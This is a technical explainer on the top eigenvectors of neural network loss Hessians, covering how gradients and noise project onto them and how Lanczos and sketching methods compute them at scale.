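# The top eigenvectors of a neural network's loss Hessian, and how gradients and weights project onto them

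## Loss, gradient, Hessian and eigen-directions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, or weights. The loss is a number that measures the network's mistakes on a set of examples, and training searches for parameter values that make it small. The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and it describes how the loss curves around their current values. The loss usually curves sharply along a few directions in parameter space and hardly at all along the millions or billions of others. Those few directions are the Hessian's top eigenvectors, the ones with the largest eigenvalues. They limit the size of the steps that training can take, and researchers have studied for about a decade how much of the gradient, its sampling noise and the weights lies along them.

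### The loss and its gradient

Write θ for the list of all p parameters, a point in a space of p dimensions. On training example i the network computes an output, and a loss function turns the gap between output and target into a number ℓᵢ(θ). The training loss is the average over all N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Nearly all the work on this subject uses squared error or cross-entropy as the loss. Squared error is ½‖y − z‖² for a target y and an output z. Cross-entropy is the usual choice for classifiers and for language models, whose classes are the entries of a vocabulary. The network outputs a score zₖ, called a logit, for each class k, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. It is 0.105 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6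 when it is 0.01.

The gradient g is the list of slopes of L, one for each of the p parameters. Each step of gradient descent moves the parameters a little way downhill, from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Computing the full gradient, which is the average over all the training data, takes a pass through the whole training set. Most training therefore uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which averages the gradients of a random mini-batch of B examples and uses that average to take the step. A mini-batch gradient is the full gradient plus sampling noise.

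### The Hessian and its eigenvectors

The Hessian H is a p × p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the loss's slope in parameter i changes as parameter j changes. An eigenvector of H is a direction v that H only scales, Hv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along v. Because H is symmetric, it has p mutually orthogonal eigenvectors, which can serve as a new set of axes for parameter space. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

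A two-parameter example shows why the new axes are useful. Let H have the rows (500.5, 499.5) and (499.5, 500.5). Multiplying H by (1, 1) gives (1000, 1000), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so these two vectors are eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1000 and 1. The second derivative is 500.5 for each parameter, so looking at the parameters one at a time doesn't reveal this difference in curvature. From a point where the slope is zero, a step of length 0.1 along (1, 1), which raises both parameters equally, adds 5 to the loss. A step of the same length along (1, −1), which raises one parameter and lowers the other, adds only 0.005.

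### Gradient descent one direction at a time

Near any point θ, a Taylor expansion to second order gives

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

How far from θ this quadratic stays accurate is an empirical matter, but the standard account of stability starts here. Suppose for the moment that every eigenvalue is positive, so that the quadratic is a bowl with a lowest point. Let xᵢ be the displacement of the parameters from that lowest point, along eigenvector vᵢ. The loss above the bottom of the bowl is then ½ Σ λᵢxᵢ², and the gradient component along vᵢ is gᵢ = λᵢxᵢ. No other displacement enters into it. One step of gradient descent subtracts ηgᵢ, so

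xᵢ → (1 − ηλᵢ) xᵢ

and a problem with p coupled parameters has turned into p separate problems with one number each. If ηλᵢ is below 1, the displacement shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2 it changes sign at every step (the parameters jump across the valley) but still shrinks. Above 2 each jump lands farther out than the last one, and the displacement grows exponentially. The step is stable along vᵢ only if λᵢ < 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, begin with this calculation; the regime in their title, where sharpness hovers near 2/η, is where much real training seems to take place.

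In the earlier example with curvatures 1000 and 1, gradient descent converges along the sharp direction only if the learning rate is below 0.002, although any rate below 2 would work for the flat direction alone. Suppose η = 0.0019 and descent starts one unit from the minimum along each direction.

| | Curvature 1000 | Curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient component at the start | 1000 | 1 |
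| Factor per step, 1 − ηλ | −0.9 | 0.9981 |
| Displacement after 100 steps | 0.000027 | 0.83 |
| Gradient component after 100 steps | 0.027 | 0.83 |
| Loss left after 100 steps | 0.00000035 | 0.34 |

The displacement along the sharp direction falls to 1% of its starting value in 44 steps, while along the flat direction this takes about 2,400. Raising the learning rate to 0.0021 would barely speed up progress along the flat direction, and it would make the sharp displacement grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, to almost 14,000 times its starting value after a hundred steps.

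The same algebra shows that a direction can have a large gradient component but little loss left to remove. Since xᵢ = gᵢ/λᵢ, the loss that can still be removed along vᵢ is gᵢ²/(2λᵢ). *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity to locate the excess loss of a language model across its spectrum. For a gradient component of 1, the removable loss is 0.5 where the curvature is 1, and 0.0005 where it is 1000. The curvature also affects how much a single step lowers the loss along vᵢ. The decrease is ηgᵢ²(1 − ηλᵢ/2), and the factor in brackets falls to zero as λᵢ approaches 2/η. In the table's example, the decrease along the sharp direction is only 5% of ηgᵢ², the amount expected from the slope alone.

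### Projections and shares

The projection of a vector onto a unit eigenvector vᵢ is its component along that axis; for the gradient this is the gᵢ above. The k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the top subspace, and everything at right angles to them is the bulk subspace. Researchers often set k to the number of classes in the data, for reasons that have to do with the shape of the spectrum. Any vector splits into a top part and a bulk part, and by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The top share of the gradient is accordingly

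‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

which is the definition that Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, introduced. With k = 1, the gradient in the table has a top share of 0.999999 at the start and about 0.001 after a hundred steps, because gradient descent has by then used up the slope in the sharp direction. The displacement, meanwhile, begins with a top share of 0.5. Two vectors at the same point can have very different shares, and so can one vector at two moments.

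The share of a vector's squared length that lies along the top k eigenvectors is hard to interpret without knowing the share expected by chance. If a vector in p dimensions points in a uniformly random direction, each component contributes 1/p of the squared length on average, so k components contribute k/p. For ten eigenvectors in a network with a million parameters, the chance level is 0.00001. A measured share of 0.01 is small, but it is a thousand times the chance level.

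Some papers report the ratio of lengths, ‖g_top‖/‖g‖, without squaring it. An unsquared ratio of 0.7 corresponds to a top share of 0.49, so slightly less than half of the gradient's squared length lies in the top subspace. The unsquared ratios for the top and bulk parts do not add up to one; for this gradient, they are 0.7 and 0.71. The chance level is also different without squaring. In the million-parameter example, it is √(k/p), or 0.003, rather than 0.00001.

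The subspace overlap measures how similar two subspaces are, such as the top subspace now and the top subspace a thousand steps later. To compute it, take an orthonormal basis of one subspace, find the fraction of each basis vector's squared length that lies in the other subspace, and average these fractions. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5. Rotating eigenvectors within their subspace doesn't change the overlap. For example, if two top eigenvectors rotate by 45 degrees within the plane they span, each keeps only half of its squared length along its old direction, but the plane's overlap with its former self is still 1.

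Gur-Ari and colleagues also use the word "overlap" for the cosine of the angle between g and Hg, which takes much less computation than finding any eigenvector. This cosine behaves more like an unsquared ratio. In the two-direction example, a gradient with equal components along both axes has a top share of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.71.

### Two sources of curvature

The loss is a function of the network's outputs, and the outputs are a function of the parameters. Either can bend. For an example with a single output f, the chain rule gives the Hessian of ℓ as

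ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. Averaged over the training set, the left-hand term is the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and the other is usually just a remainder: H = G + remainder. With several outputs, ∇f becomes the Jacobian J, the table of slopes of every output in every parameter, and G is the average of JᵀMJ, with M the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the outputs. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives an equivalent description: replace the network by its linear approximation around the current parameters, and G is exactly the Hessian of the loss that results.

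Squared error and cross-entropy are both convex in the outputs, so M has no negative eigenvalues and neither does G. Any negative curvature in H must therefore come from the remainder, whose weight ℓ′ depends on how wrong the outputs are. For example, consider a one-parameter network f = θ² with target 1 and squared-error loss ½(f − 1)². At θ = 0.5, the slope of f is 1, so G = 1. The error is −0.75 and the second derivative of f is 2, so the remainder is −1.5 and H = −0.5. At θ = 1, the error is zero, so the remainder is also zero and H = G = 4. Because H can have negative curvature, Meterez and colleagues use G instead in their quadratic so that it has a minimum.

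### The Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher matrix

For softmax with cross-entropy, G equals the Fisher matrix from statistics. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is q − e, where e is the vector with a 1 at the label's class and zeros elsewhere. The matrix of second derivatives is M = diag(q) − qqᵀ (Vysogorets, Dawid and Kempe, 2024, *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization*), which does not depend on the label. The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the per-example gradient Jᵀ(q − e) with itself, taken over inputs and over labels drawn at random from the network's own probabilities q. With labels drawn this way, e has mean q, so the average of (q − e)(q − e)ᵀ is the covariance of e, which is M. The Fisher matrix therefore equals G. Martens shows that the same holds for a whole family of losses, including squared error. The equality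 requires counting the softmax as part of the loss, because counting it as part of the network changes G.

The empirical Fisher matrix uses the labels in the data instead of labels sampled from the model. It takes little extra computation, because training computes those gradients anyway, and many papers use it as a stand-in for curvature. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) object that it is not an estimate of the Fisher matrix, since the training labels are not samples from the model. For example, suppose there are two classes and the network predicts (0.9, 0.1). The matrix M is then 0.09 times the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whatever the label. The outer product computed with the true label is 0.01 times that same matrix if the network is right, which is nine times too small, and 0.81 times if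 it is wrong, which is nine times too large. The average would be 0.09 only if the network were wrong on exactly a tenth of such examples, and a network that fits its training labels is wrong far less often.

Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, avoid the name "empirical Fisher" for the average outer product of the per-example gradients. Their simplest example, estimating the mean of some data points by minimizing squared error, shows why. The loss curves equally in all directions, so H is the identity matrix, but the average outer product at the optimum is the covariance of the data, and adding more data does not make the two matrices converge. The name is also ambiguous. Authors close to statistics often use it for the matrix that machine-learning papers call the Fisher, because that matrix is computed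 from the empirical inputs.

### Noise covariance

What the empirical Fisher matrix does describe is noise. The noise covariance C is the covariance of the difference between a mini-batch gradient and the full gradient. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, write it as

C = (1/B) [ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ ∇ℓᵢᵀ − g gᵀ ]

For cross-entropy, the sum inside the bracket is the empirical Fisher matrix. When the full gradient is small compared with the per-example gradients, C is close to this matrix divided by the batch size, so a batch four times as large has a quarter of the noise variance. The noise variance along an eigenvector v of the Hessian is vᵀCv. The top share of the noise is the sum of these variances over the top k eigenvectors, divided by the total variance.

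C and H can have similar eigenvectors without being proportional. Zhang and colleagues point out that multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 and C by 100, so any constant of proportionality between them would depend on the scale of the loss.

### The preconditioned Hessian

Most large networks are trained with Adam or another adaptive optimizer, which gives each parameter its own step size based on how large its recent gradients were. The update is θ − ηP⁻¹g, where P is a diagonal matrix. Rescaling each parameter by the square root of its entry in P turns this into ordinary gradient descent on a loss whose Hessian is P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2). The largest eigenvalue of this preconditioned Hessian, not that of H, determines whether the step is stable. If the curvatures 1000 and 1 belong to two separate parameters, P = diag(100, 1) reduces them to 10 and 1, and the limit on η rises from 0.002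 to 0.2. The matrix with rows (500.5, 499.5) and (499.5, 500.5) has the same two curvatures, but its steep direction is an equal mixture of both parameters, and no pair of separate step sizes can bring the ratio of its curvatures below 1000.

Adam also averages gradients over recent steps, which changes the threshold. In *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) derive a threshold of (2 + 2β)/((1 − β)η) for an averaging constant β and a fixed P, or 38/η at the common setting β = 0.9. The formula is only approximate for Adam itself, because P keeps changing during training. The top eigenvectors of the preconditioned Hessian are in general not those of H, so a top share computed with one set is little guide to the top share computed with the other.

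### Where training stops

At an exact minimum, the gradient is zero and no Hessian eigenvalue is negative. Trained networks rarely reach one. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) noted that gradients were small but clearly not zero, and that some negative eigenvalues remained, long after SGD had stopped making meaningful progress. The gradient norm can even stay level or rise while the loss is still falling, according to *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024).

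The top share of the gradient is undefined at an exact minimum, where the gradient is zero, so it can be measured in a trained network only because some gradient remains. Along a direction of negative curvature, the factor 1 − ηλ exceeds 1 at every positive learning rate, so the displacement grows with each step. With λ = −1 and η = 0.0019, it doubles about every 365 steps. The quadratic model therefore eventually diverges, even when every positive eigenvalue is below 2/η. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose training still remains stable.

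## Computing the top eigenvectors of a very large Hessian

All of these measurements need eigenvectors of H, but H is too large to store. For a network with 100 million parameters, it has 10¹⁶ entries, which would fill 40 petabytes at four bytes each. A standard eigendecomposition would take on the order of p³ = 10²⁴ operations. A single vector takes up only 0.4 GB, so practical methods store only vectors. They multiply H by between ten and a few thousand vectors and reconstruct the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from the products.

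### Hessian-vector products

If the parameters move a small distance r along a vector v, the gradient changes from g to approximately g + rHv. So Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v, and it is also the gradient of an ordinary number:

Hv = d/dr ∇L(θ + rv) at r = 0, which equals ∇(gᵀv)

The two forms agree because v is constant. Differentiating Σⱼ gⱼvⱼ with respect to θᵢ gives Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ, which is entry i of Hv. For example, the two-parameter loss L = a²b has gradient g = (2ab, a²). With v = (1, 2), gᵀv is 2ab + 2a², whose gradient is (4a + 2b, 2a). The Hessian has rows (2b, 2a) and (2a, 0), and its product with v is the same vector.

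*Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1994) turned this identity into a general procedure that differentiates every line of the gradient program in the direction v. The result is exact up to rounding and takes about as much computation as another gradient evaluation, so time and memory grow with p rather than p². With automatic differentiation software, this now takes a couple of lines of code, which compute the gradient, take its dot product with v, and differentiate the resulting number.

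In theory, a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as two gradient evaluations. In timings published on ICLR Blogposts, a site for articles connected with the machine-learning conference ICLR, the JAX library came close to this, with a product taking two to three times as long as a gradient for an image network and two transformers. With PyTorch, the transformers took four to five times as long, and products generally needed two to three times the memory of a gradient. The fast "fused" attention code used in language models does not support the second differentiation, so *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses a plain version of attention for its curvature measurements. Products with the Gauss-Newton matrix G take roughly half the time and half the memory of Hessian products, according to *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces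 at Scale using Sketched Methods* (Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues, 2025).

An older approach skips the second differentiation and compares two gradients:

Hv ≈ [∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)] / 2ε

Pearlmutter advised against such differences because subtracting two nearly identical vectors loses precision. The approach is being used again for very large models, whose parameters are split across many GPUs. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) have each GPU shift its own portion of the parameters and then run two ordinary gradient passes, so no GPU has to gather all the parameters just for this calculation.

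One part of the error grows as ε² and the rounding part grows as 1/ε, so ε can be neither too large nor too small. For a unit vector v and 32-bit arithmetic, Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best ε lies between 0.001 and 0.01 and leaves an error of about 10⁻⁵. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the usable range was lower. The outliers in the spectrum were clear for ε between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.01 and 0.00001 they disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A badly chosen ε can therefore produce a plausible spectrum that lacks its most important feature. Trying several values helps catch this.

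### Power iteration

The simplest way to get an eigenvector from Hessian-vector products is to multiply a vector by H, rescale it to unit length, and repeat. If H has eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1, each multiplication scales the vector's components along the three eigenvectors by those factors. Without the rescaling, (1, 1, 1) becomes (10, 1, 0.1), then (100, 1, 0.01), so the vector's direction approaches the first eigenvector. The eigenvalue estimate is vᵀHv / vᵀv, where v is the current vector.

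| Multiplications | Vector, with first entry scaled to 1 | Share of squared length along the top eigenvector | Eigenvalue estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 0.333 | 3.7 |
| 1 | (1, 0.1, 0.01) | 0.990 | 9.91 |
| 2 | (1, 0.01, 0.0001) | 0.9999 | 9.9991 |
| 3 | (1, 0.001, 0.000001) | 0.999999 | 9.999991 |

Deflation finds the next eigenvector by removing the component along the first one, which leaves (0, 1, 1), and iterating again. The vector becomes (0, 1, 0.1), then (0, 1, 0.01), and approaches the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. In practice, the component along the first eigenvector has to be removed at every step, because a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ in that direction grows tenfold per step relative to the component along the second eigenvector and would be just as large after eight steps.

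The example converges quickly because the second eigenvalue is a tenth of the first. The unwanted part is multiplied by |λ₂/λ₁| at each step, so with eigenvalues of 10 and 9.9 it takes about 460 steps to shrink a hundredfold, instead of two. The individual eigenvectors are therefore slow to separate, but the eigenvalue estimate is much less affected, since any mixture of the two eigenvectors gives a value between 9.9 and 10.

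Power iteration also favors the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, regardless of sign. If the eigenvalues were 10, 1 and −20, the component along the third eigenvector would grow fastest, flipping direction at each step, and the iteration would settle on a direction of negative curvature. This can happen in real networks. Meterez and colleagues found that, for a language model trained with large batches, the most negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian were larger in magnitude than the positive ones. Iterating with H + 20I fixes the order by adding 20 to every eigenvalue, which makes them 30, 21 and 0. But convergence is slower, because the ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first is now 0.7 instead of 0.1, and shrinking the second component a hundredfold relative to the first takes 13 steps.

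Orthogonal iteration, the block version of power iteration, updates k vectors together and keeps them orthogonal. Each round takes k Hessian-vector products and shrinks the error in the subspace by a factor of |λₖ₊₁/λₖ|. Fernandez and colleagues rejected it for large k because neighbouring eigenvalues are then likely to be close together.

### The Lanczos method

Power iteration discards every vector except the latest one. The Lanczos method combines all of them, and gets far more out of the same number of products. It builds a sequence of orthogonal unit vectors q₁, q₂, …, starting from any unit vector q₁ and with β₀ = 0. Step j goes as follows:

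1. Compute the product Hqⱼ and the number αⱼ = qⱼᵀHqⱼ.
2. Subtract the parts along the two latest vectors: w = Hqⱼ − αⱼqⱼ − βⱼ₋₁qⱼ₋₁.
3. Set βⱼ to the length of w, and the next vector qⱼ₊₁ to w/βⱼ.

Subtracting two components is enough because H is symmetric. The component of Hqⱼ along an earlier vector qᵢ is qᵢᵀHqⱼ, which is also the component of Hqᵢ along qⱼ. Hqᵢ is a combination of q₁ through qᵢ₊₁, which are all orthogonal to qⱼ when i + 1 < j, so the component is zero.

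After m steps the α's and β's form a small m × m matrix T, with α₁ to αₘ on the diagonal, β₁ to βₘ₋₁ just above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. T is the projection of H onto the space spanned by the q's, written in the basis of the q's. T is easy to diagonalize, and its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, approximate eigenvalues of H. If u is an eigenvector of T, then u₁q₁ + … + uₘqₘ is the corresponding Ritz vector, an approximate eigenvector of H.

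With eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0.1 and the starting vector (1, 1, 1)/√3, the first step gives α₁ = 3.7 and β₁ = 4.47, and the second gives α₂ = 6.76. T has rows (3.7, 4.47) and (4.47, 6.76), and its eigenvalues are 9.958 and 0.507. Power iteration estimates the top eigenvalue as 9.91 from the same two products. The top Ritz vector has 99.5% of its squared length along the true top eigenvector. The lower Ritz value, 0.507, lies between the other two eigenvalues, 1 and 0.1. A third step would make all three eigenvalue estimates exact, because the q's would span the whole space.

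Checking the error takes almost no extra computation. For a Ritz pair with value ϑ and unit vector y, the length of Hy − ϑy equals βₘ times the absolute value of the last entry of u, and at least one true eigenvalue lies within that distance of ϑ. In the example, the bound is 0.63 and the actual error is 0.04, so the bound holds but is much larger than the error.

Lanczos's advantage over power iteration grows as the eigenvalues get closer together. Suppose the top eigenvalue is 10 and the rest lie anywhere between 0 and 9.9. Power iteration may need about 460 steps for the hundredfold reduction, while the standard bound for Lanczos is 27. Lanczos also approximates both ends of the spectrum at once, so the largest Ritz value estimates the largest positive eigenvalue, however large the negative eigenvalues are in magnitude.

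### The whole spectrum, and the gradient's place in it

T also gives an estimate of how the starting vector divides among the Hessian's eigenvectors. The squared first entries of T's unit eigenvectors are weights that sum to 1, and each weight estimates the fraction of the starting vector's squared length that lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalues near the corresponding Ritz value. In the example, the weights are 0.338 at 9.958 and 0.662 at 0.507. The exact weights are a third at each of 10, 1 and 0.1, so Lanczos has placed about a third near the top eigenvalue and combined the other two thirds at a single Ritz value.

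The approximation replaces the starting vector's true distribution over the eigenvalues with m weighted points, and it gives the exact average of any polynomial of degree below 2m. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) describes this property, known as Gaussian quadrature, and notes that no other choice of m points and weights is exact to a higher degree. The method is therefore usually called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, where "stochastic" refers to the random starting vector.

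A random start has an expected share of 1/p along every eigenvector, so its distribution over the eigenvalues matches, on average, the distribution of the eigenvalues themselves. Multiplying each weight by p turns it into a count. For the start (1, 1, 1), which has exactly equal components, multiplying by p = 3 gives 1.01 eigenvalues near 9.96 and 1.99 near 0.51. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) introduced the procedure to a machine-learning audience, averaging over a few random starts and smoothing each Ritz value into a narrow bell curve. The software package *PyHessian* (2019) computes spectral densities the same way, and also computes top eigenvalues and the trace.

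Meterez and colleagues found that one random start was enough for their language model. Far down the spectrum, each Ritz value represents a large block of eigenvalues, and the starting vector's random components average out within the block. There is no such averaging for a single top eigenvector, so its weight can be far from 1/p. However, its Ritz value is usually accurate by the end of the run, so one can count it as one eigenvalue.

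If the same procedure starts from the gradient instead of a random vector, the weights estimate how the gradient's squared length is spread over the spectrum. Adding up the weights at the k largest eigenvalues estimates the gradient's top share. If the gradient were (1, 1, 1), the estimated top share for k = 1 would be 0.338, against a true value of 0.333. This requires only T, not the Hessian's eigenvectors. A random-start run at the same point in training gives the number of eigenvalues above each curvature, which can be used to convert the share above a given curvature into the share for a given k.

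The cumulative share is easier to estimate than the share of any single eigenvector. Meterez and colleagues had to compute single-eigenvector shares by taking differences of the cumulative curve. This magnifies the curve's errors, so they first averaged over ranks from i/2 to 2i. For a model trained with Adam, the run uses the preconditioned Hessian and starts from P^(−1/2)g.

### Rounding errors and duplicate eigenvalues

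The Lanczos recurrence orthogonalizes each new vector against only the two latest vectors, and orthogonality to the earlier ones is guaranteed only in exact arithmetic. On a computer, rounding errors bring back small components of the early vectors, and the basic algorithm does not suppress them, as *Numerical determination of partial spectrum of Hermitian matrices using a Lanczos method* (2012) observes. *Investigation of Strongly Correlated Electron Systems with Cellular Dynamical Mean Field Theory* (2007) summarizes a theorem by the numerical analyst Chris Paige, which shows that the new vectors pick up large components along Ritz vectors that have already converged, usually the top eigenvectors. The procedure then finds the same eigenvector again, and T acquires several nearly equal eigenvalues where H has only one. Numerical analysts call the extra copies ghosts.

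How much the loss of orthogonality matters depends on what the Lanczos output is used for. *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) gives an example in which the computed T is far from its exact-arithmetic counterpart, with several ghosts near the top eigenvalues, and the q's are no longer orthogonal at all. *A simple stability analysis of the Lanczos algorithm in finite precision arithmetic* (2026) explains that Ritz values still converge to true eigenvalues, and that quantities computed from T are often nearly as accurate as they would be without rounding. A spectral density estimate can therefore still be accurate after orthogonality is lost, although the steps that produce copies don't help resolve the rest of the spectrum.

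The consequences are worse for a top subspace. If three of the ten largest Ritz values are copies of λ₁, the ten vectors cover only eight distinct eigenvectors, and summing a gradient's squared projections onto them counts the first eigenvector three times. Reorthogonalization fixes this by subtracting from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones. It requires keeping all m vectors in memory and extra arithmetic that grows as m²p. Selective schemes save some of this work by reorthogonalizing only when and where needed.

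Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence lost accuracy at around step 100 regardless of numerical precision, so they kept every vector and reorthogonalized repeatedly. Even then, storing the vectors in 16-bit floating point reduced accuracy, though 64 bits was no better than 32. Granziol and Juarev also used full reorthogonalization, but saw only minimal differences on Pythia-160M when they stored the vectors in bfloat16, another 16-bit format. The results probably differ because Granziol and Juarev compared the overall shape of the spectrum and its outliers, whereas Meterez and colleagues wanted eigenvalues up to a million times smaller than the largest.

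### Sketching a thousand eigenvectors at once

Each Lanczos step needs the result of the previous one, so extra machines can speed up a single product but cannot compute many products in parallel. Fernandez and colleagues wanted more than a thousand eigenvectors, and adapted a technique from randomized linear algebra, called sketching, in which all the random test vectors are chosen in advance. Their version, SEIGH, works in four stages:

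1. Draw n random vectors, the columns of a matrix Ω, and compute the products HΩ, on as many machines as are available.
2. Orthogonalize the products to get n orthonormal vectors, the columns of Q.
3. Estimate the small n × n matrix C = QᵀHQ, which is H restricted to the span of Q.
4. Diagonalize C as UΛUᵀ. Λ then holds the approximate eigenvalues of H, and the columns of QU are the approximate eigenvectors.

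Each column of HΩ is the result of one step of power iteration from a random start, so directions with large curvature dominate it. A single column mixes many such directions, but n columns together approximately span the top n. Computing C directly would take another n Hessian-vector products. SEIGH avoids most of these by taking dot products of the existing results with a second, independent set of random vectors and solving a least-squares problem for C, so it needs only slightly more than n Hessian-vector products in total.

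The largest network in the study was ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. One decomposition used 1,500 random vectors and a Hessian averaged over 5,000 images, and took a little over a day on up to fifteen A100 GPUs. Memory is the limiting factor, since storing 1,000 eigenvectors for a network this size takes about 50 GB, as does storing 100 eigenvectors for a network ten times larger. On a network of 7,030 parameters, small enough for an exact decomposition, the sketch closely reproduced the exact overlap between the top subspace and the largest weights.

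SEIGH has limitations. The precision of a sketch drops sharply for the last of the n eigenvectors, so fewer than n are usable. Because SEIGH makes only one pass over H, a long tail of moderate eigenvalues can leak into the result, and the method depends on most eigenvalues being very close to zero. SEIGH also ranks eigenvalues by magnitude, so its "top" subspace may include directions of strong negative curvature.

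Fernandez and colleagues did not use Lanczos because its matrix-vector products must be computed sequentially and because it is numerically unstable on matrices with many near-zero eigenvalues. The products are still sequential, but the instability is less of a concern now that Meterez and colleagues have run 1,200 reorthogonalized steps and found very close agreement in tests on artificial spectra with known eigenvalues.

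### What large runs need and what they can resolve

| | Fernandez and colleagues | Meterez and colleagues | Granziol and Juarev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Image classifier, 11.7 million parameters | Language model, 168 million parameters with embeddings | OpenAI's open-weight language model, 120 billion parameters |
| Method | Sketch with 1,500 random vectors | Lanczos, 1,200 steps | Lanczos, 10 steps |
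| Data per product | 5,000 images | 10 million tokens | WikiText-2, in sequences of 64 tokens |
| Vectors kept | All | All, about 750 GB | Only those the recurrence needs |
| Output | Over 1,000 eigenvectors | Spectrum over six orders of magnitude, with approximate eigenvectors | Rough outline of the spectrum |

Meterez and colleagues count 150 million parameters in their model, excluding the embedding layers, but each Lanczos vector has to cover all 168 million. At four bytes per number, 1,200 vectors fill about 750 GB, which the team spread over 16 H100 GPUs. A run of 1,200 products over 10 million tokens each processes 12 billion tokens, four times as many as the model saw in training. If a product takes as much computation as two gradient evaluations, a run takes about eight times the computation of training the model. The team made 72 runs, one from a random start and one from a gradient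 start for each of four matrices at nine checkpoints. Increasing the data to 100 million tokens per product made no significant difference to the spectrum.

The large number of steps was needed to reach small eigenvalues. By Meterez and colleagues' rule of thumb, m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m², so 1,200 steps reach values 1.4 million times smaller than the largest. The reach is shorter for H than for G because H's spectrum has a negative end as well as a positive one, and Lanczos must resolve both, which roughly halves the effective number of steps. The 1,200 Ritz values also cannot represent 168 million eigenvalues individually. The outermost ones can match individual eigenvectors, while those farther in describe whole blocks, so the run shows the shape of the tail without identifying its eigenvectors.

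The same depth would be impractical for the 120-billion-parameter model. Storing one vector at 32 bits takes 480 GB, so 1,200 would take 576 TB. Granziol and Juarev stopped after ten steps and did not reorthogonalize. Rounding error is probably a minor concern in so short a run, because Meterez and colleagues saw accuracy fail only near step 100. Resolution is a more serious limit. By the λ₁/m² rule, ten steps resolve eigenvalues down to λ₁/100 at best, or about λ₁/25 if half the steps go to the negative end of the spectrum.

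Ten steps can locate the extremes of the spectrum if these are far from the other eigenvalues, and here they revealed very large negative eigenvalues. They cannot show how many outliers there are, because only ten Ritz values represent the whole spectrum, and they reveal little about the shape of the tail. A random starting vector also has only one part in 120 billion of its squared length along the top eigenvector, so a direction that stands out only moderately may not show up within ten steps. The run also doesn't yield eigenvectors, because combining the q's into Ritz vectors requires storing them or generating them again. Granziol and Juarev call the plot only indicative, partly because they do not know what data the model was trained on.

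Working on one layer at a time makes the problem smaller. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, ran Lanczos separately on small groups of parameters to compare variants of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes language models by training small added matrices. The largest eigenvalue of such a block is a lower bound on the sharpness of the full Hessian. But the block's eigenvectors can differ from those of the full Hessian, because the block leaves out all curvature that couples one layer to another. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessian of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model by random vectors, with and without the terms linking its 28 layers. The cosine between the two results averaged 0.31. That is more than the 0.19 expected if every pair of layers contributed equally, but far below the value near 1 that would justify treating the layers separately.

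## What the spectrum looks like

In a trained image classifier, nearly all of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero. A few positive ones, roughly as many as there are classes, are far larger than the rest, and some small negative ones usually remain. Language models can have thousands of large eigenvalues, which decline smoothly into a long tail. Once Adam's rescaling is included, their negative eigenvalues can be as large as the positive ones.

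### Small networks with exact spectra

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, studied networks small enough that they could compute every eigenvalue. One set had a single hidden layer and was trained to classify 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset with ten classes. A network in this set with ten hidden units has 7,960 parameters. After training, most eigenvalues were at or near zero, and a handful of positive ones were much larger. Adding hidden units increased the number of eigenvalues near zero but changed the large ones little.

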